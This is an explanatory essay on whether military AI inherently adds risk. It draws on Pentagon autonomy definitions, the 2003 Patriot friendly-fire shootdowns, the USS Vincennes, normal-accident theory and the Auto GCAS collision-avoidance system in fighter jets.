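# Does AI in defence inherently add risk? The debate over zero risk and fully autonomous weapons

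## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect incoming missiles, sort intelligence, recommend targets and guide drones. Two separate claims recur in the debate over whether they should. The first is that using AI in defence inherently adds risk, whatever the system and whoever runs it. The second is that no fully autonomous weapon can be free of risk. Here, a fully autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets with no person taking part after activation. People who agree on the wording of either claim can still mean quite different things by it.

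Weapons that steer themselves are much older than the present wave of AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, begin their short history in 1916. That year John Hays Hammond Jr. invented a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that it would lead to self-guiding boats and torpedoes. During the Vietnam War the United States began dropping bombs that steered themselves onto bridges people had chosen as targets. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person, and part of the debate is about systems like these, which have been in service for forty years.

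### What "no zero risk" can mean

Taken at its plainest, the claim is that the chance of failure never reaches zero. That is true, and it is true of every weapon. Rifles jam, bombs fall short and pilots misread maps. The main US policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and its drafters concede the point in their glossary. To minimise failure, they write, is to bring unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. They expressly rule out the lowest possible risk as the goal, since a weapon could reach it by never engaging anything. (Even that would only move the risk elsewhere. An air-defence battery that never fires harms nobody directly and lets the missile through.)

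The same glossary entry lists many things that can go wrong, including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattack and unanticipated situations. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against these weapons, treats the list as official recognition of their weaknesses. The list does recognise them, but most of the entries apply to older weapons too. Decoys and unanticipated situations are probably more of a problem when nobody is watching the weapon to notice that something is wrong.

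A stronger claim is that nobody can show that the chance of failure is low enough. Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose testers run a weapon *n* times, each run independent of the others, and see no failures. If the true chance of failure per use is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 per cent only once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses therefore takes roughly 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble war, where the enemy tries to create conditions that differ from those in which the model was tested. Engineers call a difference between test conditions and those in use distribution shift.

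How much this matters depends on the system. Engineers can simulate millions of runs of a bounded task in simple surroundings and reason about the rest, but they cannot do this for a weapon that must tell combatants from civilians in a town it has no data on. Human platoons have not been tested in 30,000 trials either. The claim about proof may therefore be right for one weapon and wrong for another, and this can change over time. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, deliberately limited his reliability argument to current systems. He argued that the most advanced general AI systems of "today" are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may yet prove critical to national defence.

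Many people want to conclude that nobody should field these weapons, but that conclusion requires a premise beyond an imperfect or unproven failure rate. The premise could be that whatever the weapon would replace is safer, or that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to field a weapon, because mistaken killings cannot be undone. It could also be that a machine should not select people to kill even if it never makes a mistake. Better test results give people who hold this last view no reason to change their minds.

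### Risk compared with what

The claim that AI inherently adds risk is almost trivially true if it only means that AI creates new ways for a weapon to fail. Any software added to a weapon does this, because software can contain coding errors. But the same software may also remove failures that were more common. The claim worth testing is that AI always increases overall risk. Testing it requires a baseline, which is the people, procedure or older system that the AI replaces.

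The human baseline against which AI is compared can be poor. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a mistaken shooting by his Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. He still presents the essay as a case for human judgment, and this is consistent because a poor human record shows only that there is room for improvement. Someone would still have to show that a machine would have done better in the same situation.

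A simple formula helps to keep the comparison honest:

**expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure**

The added risk is this product with the AI minus the same product without it. An invented example shows why all three terms matter. A force fires an older munition 100 times a year, one shot in 50 hits the wrong thing, and each such error kills two people, so the expected toll is four deaths a year. A new guidance system cuts the error rate to one in 200, but the munition is now so cheap and easy to use that the force fires it 1,000 times a year, and the expected toll rises to ten. Total harm is two and a half times higher even though each shot is a quarter as likely to hit the wrong thing. Whether the AI added risk depends on what the extra 900 shots replaced. If they replaced artillery fire on the same villages, the baseline should include the harm from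 that artillery.

AI can raise or lower each term. It can raise the number of uses by easing a shortage of people. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report that a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six people to fly one small drone to its target. If software does some of that work, the same unit can carry out more strikes. Better aim can lower the number of uses, because one shot may be enough where ten were needed. The chance of failure may fall because a computer does not tire, or rise because the scene is unlike anything in its training data. The harm per failure may shrink with a smaller warhead or a working abort command, or grow if the weapon fires repeatedly before anyone can stop it.

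An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together, which matters a good deal with software. If 1,000 drones each have a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, and their failures are independent, the force should expect one bad attack a day, and the chance of ten on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 1,000 drones instead share a flaw that some condition triggers on one day in 1,000, the average is still one bad attack a day, but on that day all 1,000 drones attack the wrong target at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Human soldiers make many mistakes, but they seldom make the same one at the same time.

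The formula also doesn't specify who suffers the harm. Risks to civilians, to a force's own troops and allies, and to peace between states need separate accounts. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary in June about the danger that hastily revised rules on autonomy would pose to American servicemembers, allies and partners. In its press release, Gallego's office added civilians in the countries that host US forces. A measure that protects one group can leave another no safer, or in more danger. Bondar and Mande point to a US F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026. Rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. An uncrewed aircraft would have spared the crew and the rescuers that danger, but it would not have protected people on the ground from its bombs. A government may also find it easier to order the mission when it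 risks no pilots.

Risk to peace is the hardest to calculate this way. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that without shared rules, accidents and miscalculations with these weapons will probably feed a spiral of escalation. That could be right, but wars between major powers are rare as well as enormously harmful, and there aren't enough past cases to estimate the chance that an autonomous weapon starts one.

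### How the Pentagon defines autonomy

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets" without further input from the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates, decide when to fire and home in on the target by itself. An operator-supervised, or human-supervised, system is formally a kind of autonomous weapon, though in everyday speech it falls between the two. It selects and engages targets on its own, but an operator can halt it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

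Outside the directive, people describe a weapon's autonomy by where the human is in relation to a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these terms to the directive's. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", supervised ones have a human "on the loop", and the rest have the human "out of the loop", which many call full autonomy. The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous weapon". Horowitz, discussing the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, complains that "nobody knows what they mean" when people use the phrase.

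Some analysts would reserve the word "autonomous" for machines capable of a higher degree of reasoning. According to an article in Just Security, the International Committee of the Red Cross leaned that way in 2014. The Pentagon's definition also covers simple machines such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters until it detects a radar and then dives on it. This definition is clearer because an investigator can usually establish whether a person chose the target, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how much a machine reasons.

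Some cases are still hard to classify. Under the directive, a specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, while a particular model of tank is too general to count. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person or the swarm selected those targets.

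The directive does not ban any of these weapons. Its central rule is that their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, but it can then operate autonomously, without a person approving each shot. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision.

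US officials deliberately left "appropriate" without a fixed meaning. In a 2016 statement cited by Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea can reasonably have more freedom than a drone above a market. This flexibility gives outsiders little basis for judging a particular deployment, and much depends on the senior officials who must approve most new autonomous weapons. The wording may also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that deadline passed in early September with no public report of a new text.

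### Where in an operation the AI sits

Horowitz and Kahn think the usual question, whether a weapon is autonomous, is poorly framed because autonomy is a matter of degree. In their view, a weapon is more autonomous the more discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. A homing missile released at one identified ship has very little discretion, but a missile with the same seeker has more if it is sent to search a wide area for an hour.

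Horowitz and Kahn also separate three stages that people tend to merge in public debate. Leaders decide to start a military operation, commanders and their staffs work out what to strike, and operators then use particular weapons against those targets. Some militaries now use AI in the middle stage, in decision-support systems that analyse data and recommend targets to the people who decide. They do not class these as weapon systems, and the weapon that carries out the strike may have a lot of autonomy or almost none.

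The division matters for measuring risk because an error can enter at one stage and cause harm at another. An accurate missile will destroy a clinic if the target list labels the clinic a barracks. Counting that as a weapon failure would lead engineers to work on the missile instead of the system that produced the list.

Bondar and Mande would count the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones as an autonomous weapon system once it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. They disagree with Horowitz and Kahn partly about timing, since they expect such software to work without a human in the loop "soon", while Horowitz and Kahn describe a process in which people still make the decisions. But Bondar and Mande go further when they suggest covering any agent within the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include software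 that only advises, which their own definition excludes. Their narrower definition is more convincing, because software no longer supports a human decision when nobody decides whether to fire on its recommendation.

### Narrow and general-purpose models

The kind of AI matters as well as where it is used. A narrow model does one job, such as recognising vehicles in images. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can do many tasks, including ones its makers never tested. Testers can list a vehicle recogniser's possible answers and count how often each is wrong. They can't do this for a language model, because it accepts almost any text and can produce almost any text in reply.

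Horowitz and Kahn argue that software running on the weapon itself needs to be narrow and well bounded. They see no clear operational value yet in putting a language model there, and they say doing so would require much more testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no public evidence as of April 2026 that the Pentagon had put Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. The military uses Anthropic lists are intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

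Most of that work happens before anyone picks a weapon. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) identifies the most urgent problem as the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work than older, bounded systems were used for. It treats autonomy itself as a lesser concern. A language model that summarises intelligence for a targeting staff is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it, but an error in its summary can still put a building on the target list.

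## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, Iraq 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his jet. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data, so it was a simpler kind of automation than today's AI. But its crews, like many future operators of AI weapons, had to supervise a computer that classified targets faster than they could.

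Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one and displays it as a symbol on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In the Pentagon's terms, switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode turns Patriot from a semi-autonomous weapon into a human-supervised autonomous one. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

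Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, not to fight aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and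 got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

The software followed its own rules when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles in use around the world, and a jet descending without an IFF reply met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had.

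Several other protections failed that night. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment did not have those codes loaded. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and knew little about what else was flying. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own. It has nothing to do with the software.)

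The inquiry named eight contributory factors. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair, because the crew followed their rules of engagement and their training. The fault lay mainly in how the Army had crews and the machine work together. Broad criteria produce false alarms, which is tolerable if somebody checks them, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

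Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew could have waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds, which would make any human check close to a formality. The British inquiry put it at a minute, which is probably the better figure because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

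### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, another Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, defended the pilot, saying he may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. In this case a person also mistook a friend for an enemy, with little information beyond a warning that a radar was tracking him.

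After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. The batteries could stay in automatic mode. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier from central Iraq when two Patriot missiles were fired at him. Investigators and insiders have given conflicting explanations for the launch.

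The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of the incident. A Patriot battery mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and reported this to the battalion's command centre, which recorded the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch.

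In Hawley's version, the missile track on the screens came from electromagnetic interference, not from White's jet. The officer directing the battle told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Since there was no missile, the interceptor's own seeker found White's jet instead.

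*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) partly supports Hawley. Army sources told Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, that the order to ready the launchers led to an automatic launch. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement may never be settled.

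According to Central Command, software misidentified a jet and people believed it. Agreement between two batteries made them more confident than they should have been, because the batteries had the same kind of radar and software, so their errors were not independent. If each were wrong once in 100 times for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong together once in 10,000 times. If they share the flaw, the second report adds almost no evidence. In Hawley's account, the software also made the first mistake, but the launch resulted from the interaction between the officer and the system. The officer gave an order that would have been sensible if the system had been in a different mode, and the standby rule, which was meant to prevent another accident, contributed to this one. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted. Central Command disciplined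 nobody.

### What Patriot's errors and successes add up to

Hawley counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 per cent, which he calls unacceptable. The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, so there was about one error per 20,000 flights. The rate per flight is more useful to an airman about to take off, while the share of engagements against friendly aircraft is more useful to a Patriot crew deciding how far to trust the symbol on the screen.

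A system can do well on the first measure and badly on the second when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognised all nine Iraqi missiles but also labelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong 82 per cent of the time. With 900 missiles and the same software, only about 4 per cent of the alarms would have been false. The Defense Science Board makes the same point without calculating false-alarm rates. The Army had trained crews to trust a largely automatic system, which suits a heavy missile attack, and then used it where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

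The board judged that Patriot also intercepted eight of the nine missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. None of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life. These results warrant some caution because the Army badly overstated Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of that performance, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported between two and four interceptions out of 44. The 2003 count is more reliable because other sensors observed eight of the engagements.

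Patriot probably saved lives compared with having no missile defence. It also moved some of the danger from soldiers on the ground to aircrew, and the Tornado that Patriot shot down was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war. But the Army could have kept most of the protection at much less risk to pilots. According to CBS News, Patriot crews had "shot down" friendly aircraft in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, including all four F-16s in one formation. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

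Hawley writes that in response to White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Hawley had expected something like this. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies, and Hawley's early studies suggested that its automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, or unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use it. In 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which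 left too little time for step-by-step human control, and its apparent success made the Army complacent. Over the following years the Army trained its crews less and staffed them with less experienced people.

Hawley blames automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It can affect anyone who acts on a computer's recommendations, including staff who choose targets. Operators who have seen a system be right for months stop making checks. They also get less practice at the task, so they are slower to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to take over. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army conceded in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that twelve years of training focused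 on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to track other aircraft.

This weakens the case for treating a human in the loop as a safeguard in itself. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He says current systems occupy a "dangerous middle ground" because they are too unreliable to run alone but reliable enough that people supervise them badly. Two systems with the same official level of human control can therefore carry quite different risks.

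Hawley has a stake in the argument because he had warned against the automatic mode in 1992. By his own account, an investigator later told him that his paper had predicted everything. But others reached much the same view. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control.

The Army then taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise on incidents like those of 2003, but Hawley found that friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of upgraded software. In 2010, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

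Hawley nonetheless supports heavy automation in some conditions. During a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who insisted on checking every shot could be overwhelmed, so too little trust in the system would be dangerous.

### The USS Vincennes

Fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, a US Navy crew made a far deadlier error even though their computer was giving them the right information. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. As it approached, sailors called out that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain fired two missiles. All 290 people on the airliner died.

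The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing throughout. The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Members of the crew had decided that they were under attack and seem to have interpreted the figures to fit that belief. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, because the crew trusted their own interpretation of events over the machine's data.

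The Vincennes case is good evidence that a human decision is a poor baseline under this kind of pressure, but weaker evidence that a computer should have made the decision. Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but that is much easier than knowing who is aboard, and nobody can say what a fully automatic system with that day's settings would have done. The pairing of crew and computer was also partly to blame, because the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. Operators had to read it from a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Hawley lists the Vincennes among several accidents that should have alerted the reviewers of Patriot's design, but he found no mention of it in their documents.

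### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that some systems are inherently prone to serious accidents in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Engineers can make these accidents rarer, but they can't anticipate every combination of faults, and each safety device they add is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, however rare they are.

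Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts how moisture from a leaky seal shut down two pumps. A backup valve had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and over two hours to find the open one.

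Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Hawley both treat the two Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. The F/A-18 shootdown fits that description well if Hawley's account is right, because interference, a safeguard, a forgotten setting and a missile's seeker combined to kill White, and hardly anyone would have thought to test them together. The Tornado shootdown is a less convincing example. The Defense Science Board said that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. An accident caused by known and neglected faults is better evidence of bad management than of a limit on what engineers can foresee. Hawley replies that specialists can predict the kinds of error that will happen, but not when or how often.

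Researchers who study high-reliability organisations doubt that a system's design determines whether it will have accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whom Hawley cites, found that some organisations run complex and dangerous operations for long periods with very few accidents. Hawley's examples include nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these organisations expect failure, look for small signs of it, and don't take a run of successes as proof of safety.

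By the US Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. The last was USS Thresher, which sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy then set up a strict programme called SUBSAFE to certify the parts that keep water out and let a submarine recover from flooding. It has lost one submarine since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have the certification.

That record shows that an organisation can make a very dangerous machine much safer. It doesn't refute Perrow, whose claim that accidents would eventually happen is hard to disprove because it sets no date. It is also an imperfect guide to air defence. Inspectors can check a submarine's welds before it leaves port, whereas a Patriot crew has to identify moving objects within seconds while an enemy may be trying to deceive it. Hawley thought Patriot units fell well short of the standard, partly because the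 Army moved people on before they became proficient.

Even an organisation known for reliability may not be reliable at everything. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own strike group's carrier, Harry S. Truman, though both aviators ejected safely, as Janes reported. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, investigators found repeated IFF problems, and the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. Patriot crews faced a similar situation in 2003.

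### Damage before anyone can intervene

If some failures will get through, the harm each one does matters, and Scharre builds his case against fully autonomous weapons on this point. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to go wrong and before a person can correct it. That depends on its warhead, its targets and surroundings, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to notice the problem and act.

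He illustrates this with weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen. If its targeting software is faulty, it can hit only what lies in its narrow field of view, and the operator can decline to fire another. The Harpy searches a wide area for two and a half hours, so the same fault gives it many more chances to pick a wrong target, though it can still destroy only one. A hypothetical drone carrying several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the drone had to ask a person before each attack, that person could stop it after the first mistake.

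Scharre concludes that greater damage potential is "intrinsic to the nature of an autonomous weapon system". This is probably the strongest version of the claim that AI inherently adds risk, but it only compares an autonomous weapon with an otherwise equivalent one that needs a person's approval. He accepts that the autonomous one might fail less often, which could reduce total harm. Designers can also limit the damage by giving a weapon less ammunition, less time or a smaller area to search.

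Using identical weapons makes the problem worse, because the same flaw can make them all fail in the same way, which is called common-mode failure. Scharre thinks the differences between people naturally protect against such mass errors, but training can narrow those differences. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the same software, and according to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake within seconds.

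Scharre prefers to combine machines and people. He points to C-RAM, a gun system that protects US bases from rockets and mortars. Its software marks out zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and a person still confirms each target. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that such teams are not enough, because automation can leave the human overloaded and unsure of what the system is doing. The experience of the Patriot crews supports this warning. A person can stop a second mistake only after noticing the first, and according to Riggs's sources, the crew that had just killed White was celebrating because it thought it had destroyed an enemy missile.

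Even so, human hesitation prevented further deaths in Iraq, if those unnamed sources are right. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the jet flying alongside White's as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed threat, so they had time to study the flight data and held fire. The next day, the screen of the battery involved in White's death showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire on what were probably friendly aircraft.

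## Automatic collision avoidance in fighter jets, and the case that AI lowers risk

In many US fighter jets, a computer now catches the pilot's mistakes, whereas Patriot crews had the job of catching the computer's. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a jet is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an early rescue by Auto GCAS. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above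 the ground.

Fighter pilots can also fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

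### How the system works

The software repeats one calculation throughout the flight. From the jet's position, speed and orientation, it predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover at that moment. It then compares this path with the height of the ground below, which it takes from an onboard terrain map. In simplified form:

**margin = the smallest value, anywhere on the predicted recovery path, of (height of jet − height of ground − safety buffer)**

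The software does nothing while the margin is positive, because the pilot still has time to recover. When the margin reaches zero, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Air Force Reserve Command describes the roll as abrupt. The autopilot keeps pulling up until the jet is sure to clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

The calculation uses the recovery path because an aircraft can become impossible to save well before it hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time.

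Engineers chose a single escape manoeuvre for the F-16, rather than having the computer work out the best one each time, because they could verify it in advance and because pilots already trained to recover that way and would understand what the jet was doing. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains open-source versions of the software, says slower aircraft need at least three manoeuvres because they climb less well but can turn away quickly.

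To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

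The designers of the collision avoidance system made doing no harm its first priority, not interfering with the pilot its second, and preventing collisions only its third. When two priorities conflict, the higher one takes precedence.

"Do no harm" means, for example, that the autopilot must not act if a sensor it depends on has failed, because with wrong information about the jet's orientation it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also does not act during aerial refuelling. Under the second requirement, it does not act during landings, and pilots can turn it off, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or interrupt a recovery at any time.

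The order matters because the system can only prevent crashes if pilots leave it on. In a psychological study of its development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a recovery when the jet was in no danger, would probably make pilots turn it off. A version that intervened more readily might therefore prevent more crashes in a simulator but fewer in service. But with the chosen order, the system will sometimes do nothing when it could have saved someone.

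Auto GCAS does nothing by default, which usually leaves the pilot no worse off than in a jet without it. Patriot's automatic mode fired unless somebody stopped it, and an air-defence battery has no default that is equally safe.

### Twelve jets and thirteen pilots

The latest count comes from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, who told a conference that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December both the figure and that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The count may be out of date, since Hobbs and Li (2023) gave the same one three years earlier in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*.

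Each rescue on the list involves a judgement about what would have happened without Auto GCAS. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground, but harder when the pilot was regaining consciousness, as with an F-16 pilot, call sign Ocho, who remembered starting to pull up when Auto GCAS had already begun its recovery.

Between 1979 and the system's introduction, 87 Air Force F-16s flew into the ground, killing 69 people, or about two a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The FAA VAIL Project says no F-16 crashed this way in more than eight years after installation, but this can only be true of jets that had the system. Two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in late 2014, when the Air Force had only just begun fitting it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Another died in Michigan in December 2020, in a jet without it.

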